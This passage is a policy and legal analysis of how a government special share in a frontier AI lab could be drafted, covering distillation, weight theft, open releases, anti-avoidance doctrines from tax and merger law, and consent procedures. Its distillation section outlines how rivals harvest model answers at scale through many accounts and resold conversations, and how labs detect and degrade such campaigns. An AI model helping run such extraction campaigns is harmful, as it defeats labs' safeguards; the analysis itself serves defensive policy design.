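In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made the broadest accusation. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names six companies and calls distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". It also claims that Moonshot used significant amounts of Fable data to train K3.

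The advisory dates DeepSeek's copying for R1 and V3 to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but its list of the models copied includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, even though OpenAI published that model's weights for anyone to use. These errors do not disprove the main accusation, but they are a reason not to rely on the lists.

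DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly when TechInformed reported on Anthropic's February allegations. China's government rejected the July accusation and insisted that the country's AI companies had made their progress independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that by September the Chinese government was threatening countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

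### How much copying explains

Lambert estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax collected 150 to 400 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from Claude. His team used about 20 billion for one stage of training an open model, so the amount collected is enough to make a real difference. But he does not think distillation is crucial to the Chinese labs' success, because they also have excellent reinforcement learning systems.

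Benchmark scores cannot settle the question. On an index that combines more than 50 tests, SCSP puts the best Chinese model about 26 points behind the best American one in September 2023, 3 points behind when R1 appeared in January 2025, and 9 points behind in November 2025. In a later comparison, K3 is five points behind Fable. The gap has not steadily narrowed as the reported copying has grown, but it also depends on chips, money and talent. SCSP warns that convergence does not show what caused it.

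The effect of making copying harder is probably better evidence. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites an anonymous source who said that improved safeguards against distillation had helped delay the next flagship model from Z.AI, one of the companies in the agencies' advisory. If so, Z.AI was relying on American models to some extent. But in the same week it released a smaller upgrade, which it credits to a new design. New American limits on Chinese companies' use of chips in overseas data centres may delay the flagship further, so the effect of the safeguards will be hard to isolate.

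### Why no consent right applies

Suppose a lab's articles contain all the clauses suggested so far. A foreign rival uses thousands of accounts in other people's names to collect 30 million answers from the lab's model, paying an average of 20 cents each, or $6 million in ordinary fees. It then trains its own model on the answers. The rival has bought no shares, so the ownership cap and the rules on acting in concert do not apply. The weights never left the lab's control, and nobody received its training code or instruction in its methods. The rule about running the lab's model outside the lab's control does not apply either, because the rival is running a different model with some of the same abilities.

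A minister can use a veto only when the lab proposes to do something. Here the lab's board decided to sell access to the public, perhaps years earlier, and the rival did the copying. The rival doesn't even need an account because, according to Anthropic, some labs buy conversations that resellers have saved, often without their customers' knowledge.

The lab may be able to sue for breach of its terms of use, which commonly prohibit using a model's answers to train a competing model. It would have to find the people behind the accounts and then enforce a judgment in their country. A copyright claim may not help, since several of the experts Shen cites point out that copyright does not protect a model's output. The special shareholder is not a party to the terms, so it could not sue under them.

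If the articles defined large-scale distillation as a disposal, the lab would breach them whenever a stranger distilled its model at scale, and a court order against the lab would not make the stranger delete anything. Requiring the government's consent does make sense when a lab agrees to let a particular customer train models on its answers. The articles could list that agreement with the other licences, since it is a kind of licence.

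### Theft and publication

Stealing a model's weights also involves no sale and no decision by the lab. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files about the chips and software that Google uses to train AI. A thief who took the weights would get the whole model, including abilities that nobody querying it had thought to ask about.

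Published methods can reach every competitor at once. After DeepSeek described how it had trained R1, other labs could try the same approach without paying DeepSeek or asking its permission. A lab chooses whether to publish, so a minister could be given a veto, but would struggle to review every paper, blog post and conference talk. An American court might also regard the veto as government censorship. If a lab's articles covered publication at all, it would be better for them to cover only detailed instructions for training a frontier model.

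An open release of weights is much better suited to a veto. There is no buyer, but the lab has to decide to publish the files, which labs rarely do, and publication is practically irreversible. The articles could require the government's consent before the lab makes a frontier model's weights available to the public, or to anyone free to pass them on.

The drafter would have to decide when a model stops being sensitive. A special share could borrow the AI Diffusion Rule's exemption for closed models weaker than the best open ones, but that exemption would already be broad. K3 scored 158 on the index SCSP uses and Fable scored 163, so a lab could publish a model only slightly weaker than Fable without asking the government.

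### Duties to protect the model

For distillation and theft, the articles could instead require the lab to protect its models. Unlike a veto, which matters only when the lab wants to do something on the list, this duty would apply every day, and the lab could breach it through carelessness as well as by choice. A minister can keep the weights where they are by refusing consent to a licence, provided the lab obeys, but may learn of neglected security only after a theft, when no order to the lab can recover the files.

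A security duty needs a standard, and the lab's articles could set one by naming a level on the five-level scale for securing model weights that RAND, an American research organisation, published in 2024. The lowest level is meant to stop amateurs, and the highest to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. Naming a level would be clearer than promising to take reasonable care, although few labs could honestly promise the highest.

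Part of the duty could become a veto. Just as U.S. Steel needs consent to cut its promised investment, a lab could agree on a security plan with the government and need consent to weaken it. The veto would stop a board from cutting the security budget to save money, but it would not stop an engineer from leaving a server exposed.

The lab could also have a duty to verify the identity of large customers, look for groups of accounts that behave alike, and tell the special shareholder when it finds a campaign. A usage limit on each account would achieve little, because the campaigns Anthropic described in February averaged only about 670 exchanges per account, which a regular user could reach in a few months. Anthropic says it recognises such campaigns by patterns across accounts, such as many similar prompts aimed at one ability.

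These checks have drawbacks for honest customers. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering answers to suspected copiers so that the answers are less useful for training. A company the lab wrongly suspected would get worse answers without knowing it, so a government should hesitate before requiring this practice.

Limiting who can use a model is more reliable. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which are not open to the general public. A special share could require the minister's consent before a lab offered its most capable model to the general public, but this would give the minister power over the lab's main source of income, so most investors would probably refuse it.

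Even a lab that performed all these duties well would protect only its own models. Lambert points out that once several labs are good at something, there are plenty of places to distil it from, so a rival that one lab turned away could collect answers from another. Only a statute could set the same duties for every lab in the country.

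## Can a general anti-avoidance clause close the gaps?

A company that deals openly with a lab can still get around the government's vetoes by splitting one deal into several, none of which needs consent. The articles could include an anti-avoidance clause, which extends a rule to arrangements designed to achieve the forbidden result by other steps. Such clauses have been used longest in tax law. They work well against artificial steps but much less well against steps that make commercial sense, as most deals with a frontier lab do.

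### Three deals in six months

Suppose the lab with $60 billion of net assets has a 15 percent ownership cap and Rolls-Royce's rule on disposals, which the lab's articles extend to licences. A disposal needs consent if it is worth $15 billion or more. In January the lab licenses its weights to a cloud company for $10 billion. In April it sells the company new shares with 9 percent of the votes. In June, for another $2 billion, it gives up its legal claims against 50 researchers so that they can join the company.

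None of these deals needs consent. Even if the licence and the release of the researchers count as connected, they total only $12 billion. Yet by July the cloud company can run the lab's model, employs many of the people who built it and is a large shareholder.

Nvidia made a similar deal in August 2026 with Poolside, a start-up that makes coding models. *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory* (Dina, 2026) reports that Nvidia is paying $6 billion to license Poolside's model-building software and hire 109 staff, and that a letter about the deal denies it is an acquisition. A Chinese news report, *英伟达拟斥资60亿美元获Poolside AI模型授权，另投10亿美元并吸纳百余名员工* (杨), adds that Nvidia is separately investing $1 billion at a valuation of $12 billion, which would give it about 8 percent of the company.

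### The step-transaction doctrine

American courts can tax a series of steps as a single transaction. The Tax Adviser's *Step transaction doctrine* quotes the Tax Court's explanation, in which a taxpayer who wants to get from point A to point D stops at B and C only to change the tax bill. The court can then ignore the stops. Judges use three tests to decide whether to combine the steps:

- **Binding commitment:** when the parties took the first step, they had already bound themselves to take the later ones.
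- **End result:** the parties planned the steps from the start as parts of a single transaction with a particular outcome.
- **Mutual interdependence:** the earlier steps would have been pointless without the later ones.

Courts seldom use the binding-commitment test, which parties can easily avoid by leaving the later steps out of the contract. In April 1973 McDonald's acquired a group of restaurants from its franchisees in exchange for McDonald's stock, which the franchisees sold six months later. They had always intended to sell, but because they had never promised to, the Tax Court treated the exchange and the sale as separate steps. An appeals court combined them in 1982.

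In the example, the January licence did not oblige anyone to make the later deals, so the binding-commitment test would keep the three deals separate. The end-result test would probably combine them if emails showed that the companies had planned all three in January. Without such emails, the special shareholder would have to rely on circumstances such as timing. The tax authorities and the courts consider the time between steps, according to the law firm Wood LLP, but six months is also a normal interval between business deals.

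The interdependence test would give a mixed result. The 50 researchers are more useful to a company that can legally use the lab's weights, so a judge might treat the licence and the release as one transaction. But a 9 percent stake in a leading lab is a reasonable investment by itself. In *William R. Klauer et al. v. Commissioner*, the tax authorities argued before the U.S. Tax Court that a conservation group's purchases of three parcels of land were interdependent. The court disagreed because the group had a separate option on each parcel and could have bought any one without the others, depending on how much money Congress provided.

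### Steps without economic substance

Congress wrote a related rule into section 7701(o) of the tax code in 2010. Where the rule is relevant, a transaction has economic substance only if it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position, apart from tax effects, and the taxpayer has a substantial purpose other than saving tax. If it fails either condition, the taxpayer loses the tax benefit.

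*Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States of America* (Tenth Circuit, 2026) shows how the rule works. Liberty Global, a telecommunications company, wanted to sell its interest in a Belgian business to its British parent at a gain of $2.4 billion. It carried out a plan called Project Soy over four days in December 2018. The first three steps created $4.8 billion of earnings on paper, which let the company treat the gain from the fourth step, the sale, as a deductible dividend. It later sued for a refund of nearly $110 million.

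Liberty Global admitted that the first three steps had not meaningfully changed its position and had no substantial purpose besides tax. It argued that it was still entitled to the deduction because it had followed the letter of the tax code. In April 2026, the appeals court treated the four steps as one transaction and disallowed the deduction because Congress had not intended the benefit.

The dissenting judge, Allison Eid, objected that a test based on the statute's purpose gives the government a "blank check" against transactions it dislikes. In Eid's view, a court must decide whether the doctrine is relevant before it applies the two conditions. The Tax Court also held in *Patel* that this separate step is required, according to National Law Review. The penalty can reach 40 percent of the unpaid tax if the taxpayer did not disclose the transaction with the return.

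A similar rule in a lab's articles would not cover the three deals with the cloud company, because all three have economic substance. The lab receives $12 billion and a new shareholder, and the cloud company receives a model and a team. The special shareholder objects to the deals because they have these real effects.

### Ramsay and the British anti-abuse rule

British courts developed their own approach from *Ramsay*, a 1981 House of Lords case. A farming company had made a taxable gain on land and bought a ready-made scheme that produced a loss on one investment and a matching tax-free profit on another. The judges looked at the scheme as a whole and found that the company had not really lost anything.

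Three years later, in *Furniss v Dawson*, a family exchanged its company's shares for shares in an Isle of Man company, which immediately sold them to the real buyer. The House of Lords taxed the family as if it had sold to the buyer directly. In *Craven v White* (1988), however, the owners used a similar structure while still negotiating a sale. The judges refused, by three votes to two, to combine the steps, because the sale was not practically certain when the owners took the first step.

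Courts now regard *Ramsay* mainly as a way of interpreting statutes. They work out what a provision is meant to tax, then whether the facts, viewed realistically, fit that description. This approach can help with a broad word such as "transfer", but it helps less with a numerical threshold, because a $12 billion deal is still below a $15 billion threshold when viewed realistically.

Parliament added a general anti-abuse rule in the Finance Act 2013. It applies when a tax advantage was one of the main purposes of an arrangement and entering into it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". Under this "double reasonableness" test, the taxpayer wins even if the judge thinks the arrangement unreasonable, provided a reasonable person could defend it. The tax authority has the burden of proof and must first ask an independent advisory panel for its opinion.

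| Test | Result for the licence, the stake and the release |
|---|---|
| Binding commitment | Separate deals, because the licence did not require the others |
| End result | One deal, if the companies planned all three in January |
| Mutual interdependence | Perhaps one deal for the licence and the release, but the stake is separate |
| Economic substance | Valid deals, because each has real effects |
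| *Ramsay* | Depends on the wording of the veto and on how certain the later deals were in January |
| UK anti-abuse rule | Probably not abusive, because a reasonable person could defend them |

### What the combined deal amounts to

Even if a judge combines the three deals, the special shareholder still has to show that the combined deal needs consent, and under these articles it doesn't. The cloud company has 9 percent of the votes, which is below the cap, and it paid $12 billion for the licence and the release, which is below the threshold for disposals. The money for the new shares does not count towards that threshold, because issuing shares is not a disposal of the lab's assets.

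American merger law has the same limitation. Under Rule 801.90, authorities disregard any transaction or device that companies use "for the purpose of avoiding" their duty to report a merger, and apply the law to the substance of the deal. The FTC's *16 CFR § 801.90* (2010) gives the example of a company that sells 20 hardware stores to one buyer through five contracts of $12 million each, which close on five successive days. Each contract is below the reporting threshold, but the rule treats all five as one sale, which is above it.

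Rule 801.90 does not lower the threshold, though. FTC staff explain that a company can buy a stake just under the threshold without breaking the rule, even if it chose the amount to avoid a review, because the substance of the deal is still a purchase below the threshold. The lab could therefore price a licence at $14.9 billion without needing consent under a clause modelled on the rule.

The CFIUS rules have a broader evasion clause. The Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020) lets CFIUS review any arrangement "designed or intended to evade or circumvent" the foreign-investment statute. This clause, now in 31 CFR 800.213, makes evasion a separate ground for review, alongside foreign control and covered investments. An earlier version worked more like Rule 801.90. *Transactions or devices for avoidance*, in the Code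 of Federal Regulations, illustrates it with a foreign company that gives money to an American citizen, who informally agrees to buy a US business on the company's behalf.

Even under the broader wording, a court must decide what the parties were evading. If the articles prohibit only disposals of $15 billion or more, the lab can argue that a smaller deal complies with them. That argument is much weaker if the articles also state that the veto exists to stop any outsider from gaining, without consent, the ability to run or reproduce the lab's models. The special shareholder could then judge the three deals against that aim.

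### How often regulators have used these clauses

Rule 801.90 dates from 1978, but authorities have rarely taken anyone to court under it. HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026) calls enforcement "sporadic" and describes five cases, all settled. In the three from 1988, investors had an investment bank buy shares for them to keep their own holdings below the reporting threshold. One investor, Donald Trump, agreed to pay $750,000. In 1992 Beazer, a British construction company, agreed to pay $760,000 for using a partnership to buy shares in a takeover target.

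The most recent of the five cases involved a structure that could also defeat an ownership cap. In March 2016 the Japanese company Toshiba needed to sell its medical-equipment business before its financial year ended, which left too little time for a merger review. Canon paid about $6.1 billion for one non-voting share and options on the rest of the business. A company set up for the purpose bought the voting shares for $900 and held them until Canon exercised its options that December. In 2019 Canon and Toshiba agreed to pay $2.5 million each. BAE's limit on foreign shareholders would not have counted Canon's non-voting share.

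Toshiba had a real reason to hurry, but FTC staff did not accept it as a defence. They ask whether the benefit that motivates a structure comes from avoiding or delaying the filing. Toshiba got its money early only because Canon had not filed. A structure that saves tax for reasons unrelated to the filing does not break the rule, even if it also happens to avoid a review.

The number of court cases probably understates the effect of the rule. In November 2025 the FTC warned the drug companies Novo Nordisk and Metsera that their planned deal, in which Novo would have paid $6 billion before any review, resembled Canon's. Metsera eventually sold to Pfizer, which already had clearance. CFIUS keeps its reviews confidential, so outsiders generally cannot tell how often it has relied on its own anti-avoidance clause.

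In January 2026 the FTC's chairman said the agency was examining whether some hiring deals in the AI industry broke the avoidance rule, according to WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026). HSF Kramer thinks most do not, because companies do not have to report a non-exclusive licence or the hiring of staff, and combining the two does not create a deal they would have to report. It makes an exception for a licensor that dissolves after granting the licence, since the licence is then exclusive in practice.

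The same question would arise under a lab's articles. HSF Kramer's argument is sound for merger rules, because the law does not require companies to report every deal that weakens a competitor. A special share can have a different aim, but the articles have to state it.

### Counting shares under section 382

Section 382 of the US tax code usually works without an inquiry into motives. It is meant to stop profitable companies from buying loss-making ones for their tax losses. A company can normally deduct past losses from later profits, but section 382 limits the deduction after an "ownership change".

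To find out whether an ownership change has occurred, the company looks at each shareholder with at least 5 percent of its stock by value. It compares the shareholder's current percentage with their lowest in the past three years and adds up the increases, ignoring decreases. Smaller shareholders generally count together as one holder. An ownership change occurs if the total is more than 50 percentage points.

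| Shareholder | Three years ago | Lowest since | Now | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investor A | 10% | 10% | 28% | 18 points |
| Investor B | 0% | 0% | 15% | 15 points |
| Investor C | 12% | 5% | 14% | 9 points |
| Founder | 40% | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Small shareholders | 38% | 23% | 23% | 0 |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **100%** | **42 points** |

The total of 42 points is below the limit. Investor C counts for 9 points because it sold shares and then bought more, even though its stake is only 2 points larger than three years ago. If Investor B had an option to buy another 9 percent of the company from the founder, and the option counted as exercised, the total would be 51 points and the company would have had an ownership change.

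The Treasury at first treated options as exercised whenever that would produce an ownership change. Since a 1994 revision, an option counts only if a principal purpose of issuing or transferring it was to avoid or reduce the effects of an ownership change, and it meets another condition, such as giving its holder much of the benefit of owning the shares. So even this mechanical rule uses a purpose test for options, which investors could otherwise use to delay when a change is counted.

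Section 382 would not help much with the cloud company, because it adds only 9 points and its licence and new staff do not count. It could also penalise a lab that raised money from many unrelated investors, since their combined increases might exceed 50 points without anyone gaining control.

However, companies have successfully borrowed its 5 percent threshold. Selectica, an American software company with large tax losses, adopted a shareholder rights plan that penalised anyone who crossed 4.99 percent. Trilogy, a competitor, deliberately did so. The plan applied as soon as Trilogy bought the shares, whatever its reasons, and it diluted Trilogy's stake from 6.7 to 3.3 percent. Delaware's courts upheld Selectica's actions in 2010.

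### Moving a tax rule into the articles

A purpose test is harder to borrow from tax law for use in a lab's articles. When the Tenth Circuit looked past the form of Project Soy, it could rely on a statute, decades of tax cases and a record of what Congress wanted. A lab's articles are closer to a contract among shareholders, who may have wanted different things from the veto. Delaware's courts also do not presume special rights that the articles do not clearly express.

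Delaware's judges sometimes consult the tax tests when they interpret a contract. Liberty Media, a separate company from Liberty Global, had issued bonds whose terms restricted a transfer of "substantially all" its assets. According to Richards, Layton & Finger's *Bank of New York Mellon Trust Co. v. Liberty Media Corp* (2011), the company had made three major distributions of assets since 2004 and planned to split off two businesses. The courts had to decide whether to count all four transactions together. The trial court considered the three step-transaction tests but kept the deals separate because Liberty Media had made each decision independently and had no plan to evade the bondholders' claims, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *What Constitutes a Sale of Substantially All Assets?* (2011). Delaware's supreme court, applying New York law, also declined to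 add the deals together.

A drafter should therefore write the chosen test into the articles instead of relying on a judge to supply it. The end-result test is the most useful of the three for a lab, because it covers a planned series of deals even when each deal is worthwhile on its own and none commits the parties to the next.

The articles also cannot reproduce the tax authority's remedies. If a company misjudges a tax rule, the authority can recover the unpaid tax years later and add a penalty, but by the time anyone finds that a lab has misjudged the veto, the cloud company already has the weights. The lab has to decide before each deal whether its own purpose is to avoid the veto, and a lab that is trying to avoid it is unlikely to decide honestly. The penalties under Rule 801.90 also suggest that modest fines would deter little. Canon and Toshiba together paid about 0.08 percent of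 the price of their deal.

### Purpose or effect

An effect test would ask only what the buyer ends up with. The articles could require consent before one buyer, within any 24 months, obtained a second item from this list:

- a copy of the weights or the training code;
- more than 5 percent of the shares, with or without votes;
- more than 10 percent of the lab's key staff, with the lab's help.

The cloud company obtained the first item in January, so the lab would need consent in April, before it sold the shares. Nobody would have to read the companies' emails. The lab's lawyers or an investor deciding what to pay for the shares could check the rule in an afternoon.

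But a cloud company that wanted both a licence and an investment for ordinary reasons would also need consent. A company trying to avoid the veto could buy 4.9 percent or wait until the twenty-fifth month. A purpose test can cover those cases, but it makes the veto less predictable. Lawyers routinely advise clients to stay below limits, so almost any deal near a limit could look like avoidance.

Official guidance makes a purpose test more predictable, but officials can withdraw it. In 2003 FTC staff advised that a special dividend, a one-off payment to shareholders, could never be a device for avoiding a merger filing, but they later withdrew that advice. A lab that relied on one minister's informal view would be in a similar position if the next minister disagreed.

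How broad a purpose test should be depends mainly on what happens when a lab misjudges it. If the articles made every avoidance deal void, investors would reasonably want something like double reasonableness, which leaves a defensible deal in place. That would probably allow the cloud company's three deals. If the lab initially had only to ask for consent and wait 30 days, a broader test would be tolerable. It could apply whenever avoiding the veto was one of the main purposes of a series of deals, with a presumption that deals with the same buyer within 24 months belonged to one plan. The lab could rebut the presumption but would have to show the special shareholder its reasons before the next deal closed.

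## How could a workable definition be drafted and enforced?

A drafter would need several overlapping definitions, because no single one covers every way an outsider could gain control of a lab or the ability to run or reproduce its models. The drafter would also have to prevent the lab from weakening the definitions later, and require it to ask for the government's consent before doing anything they cover.

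### A definition in five layers

Suppose the articles require the special shareholder's written consent before any of these events:

1. Control: a person or group gains the power to direct the lab through votes, board seats or contracts, either at the lab itself or at any company above it.
2. Ownership: a person or group comes to hold more than 15 percent of the lab's shares or votes, counting convertible notes as if the holder had converted them. Holders with the same main owner, manager or government backer count as one group unless they show otherwise.
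3. Access: an investor gets a board seat, an observer's place, a say over frontier models or confidential technical information about them.
4. Capability transfer: the lab does something that lets an outsider run or modify a frontier model outside the lab's control, or reproduce one much sooner or more cheaply than it otherwise could.
5. Avoidance: the parties enter a series of deals, and one of their main purposes is to reach any of these results without consent.

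The limits would apply to both domestic and foreign buyers. The articles would name the holders already above 15 percent, such as a parent company or a founder, and exempt them until control of their stake changed.

The rule on capability transfer differs most from existing special shares because it depends on what the recipient can do afterwards, regardless of what the lab charged or kept. When China's commerce ministry investigated Meta's purchase of Manus, it had to consider whether a team, a system and operational know-how could amount to a technology export. According to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus*, that question has "no settled answer in any jurisdiction". A drafter who defines transfer by the recipient's abilities does not have to decide whether a team is an asset.

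If the articles relied only on a test of ability, the lab would be unsure whether a transfer needed consent, because the answer would depend on the recipient. Training code that is of little use to a university with 50 chips is very valuable to a cloud company with 500,000. The articles should therefore also list transfers that need consent whoever the recipient is: a copy of the weights, the training code, detailed instruction in training a frontier model, and help in hiring a large part of the key staff. The ability test would cover transfers not on the list. If the lab and the special shareholder disagreed about how the test applied, an independent technical assessor could decide, much as the auditors settle the value of a disposal at Rolls-Royce.

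The articles also have to define a frontier model. A fixed threshold for training computation would soon be out of date, and it would miss small models distilled from large ones. A simpler definition would cover every model the lab trains until the special shareholder exempts it. The lab would then have a reason to request exemptions for old models, whereas if it had to add models to a list itself, it would have a reason to leave some out.

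### Nine invented deals

The table compares this definition with a Rolls-Royce-style clause, applied to the lab with $60 billion of net assets. That clause limits each foreign holder to 15 percent of the votes and requires consent for disposals of $15 billion or more. It is unclear whether the clause would treat licences as disposals, but the table assumes in its favour that it would.

| Deal | Would a government worry? | Rolls-Royce-style clause | Layered definition |
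|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign rival buys 20 percent of the votes | Yes | Consent needed | Consent needed (ownership) |
| A domestic rival buys the lab's parent | Yes | No consent needed | Consent needed (control) |
| A foreign state fund buys 4 percent and gets a board observer | Yes | No consent needed | Consent needed (access) |
| A cloud company pays $10 billion for a copy of the weights | Yes | No consent needed | Consent needed (capability transfer) |
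| A foreign fund pays for a year of technical briefings, then buys 4 percent as planned | Yes | No consent needed | Consent needed before the purchase (avoidance) |
| A foreign lab collects millions of answers and trains its own model on them | Yes | No consent needed | No consent needed |
| The lab sells its data-centre buildings for $16 billion and rents them back | Not if the lab keeps control of the machines | Consent needed | No consent needed |
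| A bank subscribes to the lab's chatbot | No | No consent needed | No consent needed |
| A university gets a copy of the weights for three months of safety testing | Rarely | No consent needed | Consent needed (capability transfer) |

The Rolls-Royce-style clause covers one of the six worrying deals, and the layered definition covers five. These counts are weak evidence, because a drafter can always invent deals that suit the clause, so the failures are more informative. Neither clause covers the collection of answers, because the lab does nothing that it could ask permission for. The layered definition covers the briefings, but too late. The fund was not yet an investor when they began, so the lab has to ask permission only before it sells the shares, after the fund has already received a year of technical information.

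The layered definition also produces a false alarm over the university. The lab could avoid it by letting the researchers test the model on the lab's own machines without taking a copy. This is often possible even for tests that need the weights themselves.

### Keeping the definitions from changing

The other shareholders could weaken a veto by changing a word it relies on, without amending the veto itself. Article 18(a) of the Rolls-Royce articles guards against this for a list of provisions, including all of Articles 18 and 54. The company needs the special shareholder's written consent to amend or remove any of them, or for any "alteration of the effect" of one. That phrase covers a change elsewhere in the articles that weakens a listed provision but leaves its wording intact.

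Article 2, which contains the general definitions, is not on the list. Under Article 18(b), the company must notify the special shareholder of any proposed change to Article 2 and give it 20 business days to respond. The change needs the special shareholder's consent if it replies that the change would harm its rights, but the company may go ahead if it does not reply. The special shareholder must form its opinion reasonably and in good faith, which gives the company grounds to challenge an objection.

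Article 2 defines "Group", and the rule on disposals exempts transfers within the group. Suppose a lab with the same articles proposed to widen the definition to include any company in which it held at least 20 percent. If the minister's office overlooked the notice during an election campaign and the shareholders approved the change, the lab could send its weights to a company 80 percent owned by a rival. The government could argue that the new definition altered the effect of Article 18 and so needed consent under Article 18(a), which applies despite anything to the contrary in the articles. But the lab would probably win, because Article 18(b) deals specifically with Article 2 and expressly lets the company proceed after 20 business days.

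BAE Systems has a better arrangement. Article 33 contains nearly all the definitions for the company's foreign-ownership limit, and it needs written consent to change any part of that article or the article's effect. Silence never counts as consent. Three general definitions, including "Special Share" and "United Kingdom", have the same protection.

The golden share in Embraer shows what can happen without the words about effect. The Brazilian government can veto amendments to a list of provisions that includes Section 14, which limits every shareholder or group to 5 percent of the votes, but not Section 12, which defines a group. Suppose one manager runs five funds with 5 percent each and decides how all of them vote. Today they can cast 5 percent between them. If the shareholders deleted the rule on common managers from Section 12, the funds could cast 25 percent, although the text of Section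 14 would be unchanged. A drafter should protect the penalties as well as the limits, because Embraer's list also omits Section 16, under which a shareholders' meeting can suspend the rights of a holder who breaks the rules.

Definitions can also change from outside the company. Both British companies take the meaning of an "interest" in a share from DTR 5, including any later amendments. The financial regulator could therefore narrow those rules without consulting the minister, and the foreign-ownership limits would cover fewer interests. A lab's articles could use the rules as they stood on a fixed date and adopt later versions only if the special shareholder agreed.

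The articles offer much less protection against the special shareholder itself. At both British companies, the board and the minister can make regulations that stop a protected provision from applying, and neither company's clause requires them to publish those regulations. The minister can also have the company redeem the special share at any time for its face value of £1, which would end the veto. A legislature worried about this could require the minister to report to it first.

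### What silence should mean

Consent procedures differ mainly in what happens when the government does not answer. Rolls-Royce needs prior written consent for a material disposal, and Article 18 sets no deadline, so the minister can block a sale by doing nothing. That suits the government, but a buyer cannot know how long to keep its money available.

Under Embraer's bylaws, a board decision on a matter on the veto list stands if the government does not respond within 30 days. After the board approves the matter, its chairman notifies the director whom the government elected, and the company notifies the economy ministry at the same time. When the 30 days end, the board meets again to confirm the decision or, if the government vetoed it, to reconsider it. When the law also requires a shareholders' meeting to approve the matter, the government can use its veto there too, so it may get a second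 chance if it missed the first deadline. A public offer to buy the company's shares is an exception, because it needs the government's approval beforehand.

For a lab, the effect of a minister's silence should depend on whether the deal could be undone. If an investor buys 16 percent and the minister's office misses the deadline, the articles could let the purchase go ahead but still allow the minister to order a sale of the excess within, say, a year. If the lab plans to transfer model weights to a cloud company, silence should count as refusal, because an objection after the transfer would be useless. The lab would need protection against a minister who never answered, so the articles could require overdue applications to go to a named senior official, who would have to decide within two weeks and give reasons.

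The lab should also be under a standstill while the special shareholder considers a deal. It could negotiate and sign a conditional contract, but not deliver files, begin technical briefings or send its engineers to work with the buyer's. Otherwise, a company that wanted the lab's methods could learn a lot about them during the 30 days and then withdraw.

### Why a forced sale works for shares

Holders of a foreign stake above the limit in BAE or Rolls-Royce normally have 21 days from the directors' notice to sell enough shares to comply. If they do not, the company arranges the sale, in BAE's case at the best price reasonably obtainable, and pays them the proceeds. BAE's directors must also refuse to register a transfer to anyone they believe is over the limit, which can prevent a breach.

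In the meantime, the shares covered by the notice carry no votes at BAE, while at Rolls-Royce their votes pass to the chairman of the shareholders' meeting, who may use them as he or she likes. At a lab, the Rolls-Royce rule could give a large block of votes to a chairman who had supported the foreign investor, so BAE's rule is safer to copy.

These remedies work because a share is an entry in a register that the company keeps, so the company can ignore an investor's votes and transfer the shares without the investor's help. The investor gets money, the buyer gets valid shares, and the lab is in roughly the same position as before. But a licensee that has copied a model may own no shares and so have no votes to lose, and the company has no register of copies to correct.

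Even a powerful government can take months to undo a deal, as China's order against Meta shows. According to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026), Meta's purchase of Manus closed in late December, China's commerce ministry first commented on it on 8 January, and the order to reverse it came on 27 April. Quartz (2026) reported that by then former Manus employees were working at Meta's Singapore site. Meta did not cut Manus off from its data systems until June, about five months after the purchase.

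The Chinese government also used a power that no special shareholder has when it barred Manus's two founders from leaving the country. And Manus was fairly easy to give back because it does not build its own model. Its agent runs on other companies' models (Crellin, 2026, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*). If Manus had trained a frontier model, Meta could have kept a copy of the weights even after the founders recovered the company.

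A lab's articles could still attach consequences to a breach, such as ending the licence or removing the directors who approved the breach. The lab's contracts could require a licensee to accept inspections and to pay a large fixed sum if it kept a copy. These terms would deter some breaches, and a licensee with a reputation to protect would probably obey them. But the duty to give notice matters more than the penalties, because the special shareholder's best remedy is a court order before delivery, and it can't get one without knowing that a delivery is coming.

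### What a broad veto would cost

Most large funding rounds would need consent under the layered definition, because big investors usually ask for technical information or a place at board meetings. To allow for a 30-day wait, a lab that spent $2 billion a month would have to start raising money a month earlier or keep another $2 billion in cash. Some investors would not wait, and others would ask for a lower price.

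Customers would face uncertainty too. A hospital group that keeps patient records in its own data centre might want to run the model there. The lab would need a minister's consent to supply a copy, and the group might choose another lab rather than depend on that decision. If the government held a special share in only one of several competing labs, only that lab would face these disadvantages.

The government could also use the veto for political ends that have little to do with who gets the technology. R Street, a think tank that favours limited government, argues that even a minority holding becomes a means of control once officials can influence business decisions. In 2015, for example, the French government spent about $1.3 billion to raise its stake in Renault temporarily from 15 to almost 20 percent. The larger stake, together with a law that gave long-term shareholders double votes,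 let it block a resolution to keep one vote per share. At Airbus, the French president and the German chancellor negotiated over which country's workers would lose their jobs after delays to the A380 airliner. R Street also blames state ownership at Deutsche Telekom for Germany's slow progress on broadband.

These European examples mainly concern ordinary shareholdings, which let a government influence anything that comes to a vote. France could not have used a special share to buy extra votes at Renault, because the powers of a special share are fixed. Ownership of the largest telephone company is also only one of many influences on broadband policy. So the three cases are better evidence against the 5 percent or 50 percent stakes in AI companies that American politicians and executives have discussed than against a special share with a short list of vetoes.

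R Street's American example, U.S. Steel's Illinois plant, is more relevant because it involved a threat to use a special share. In a letter two months after that dispute, Trump described the share as giving the president "the ability to oversee U.S. Steel's activities", a much wider power than a right to refuse listed decisions. That power has drawn the government into the company's other disputes. By September 2026, the security agreement was complicating contract talks between the United Steelworkers and both U.S. Steel and its competitor Cleveland-Cliffs, according to Portside. Noah (2026), in *How Steelworkers Might Shape the Midterm Elections*, argued that the share had put Trump in a difficult position.

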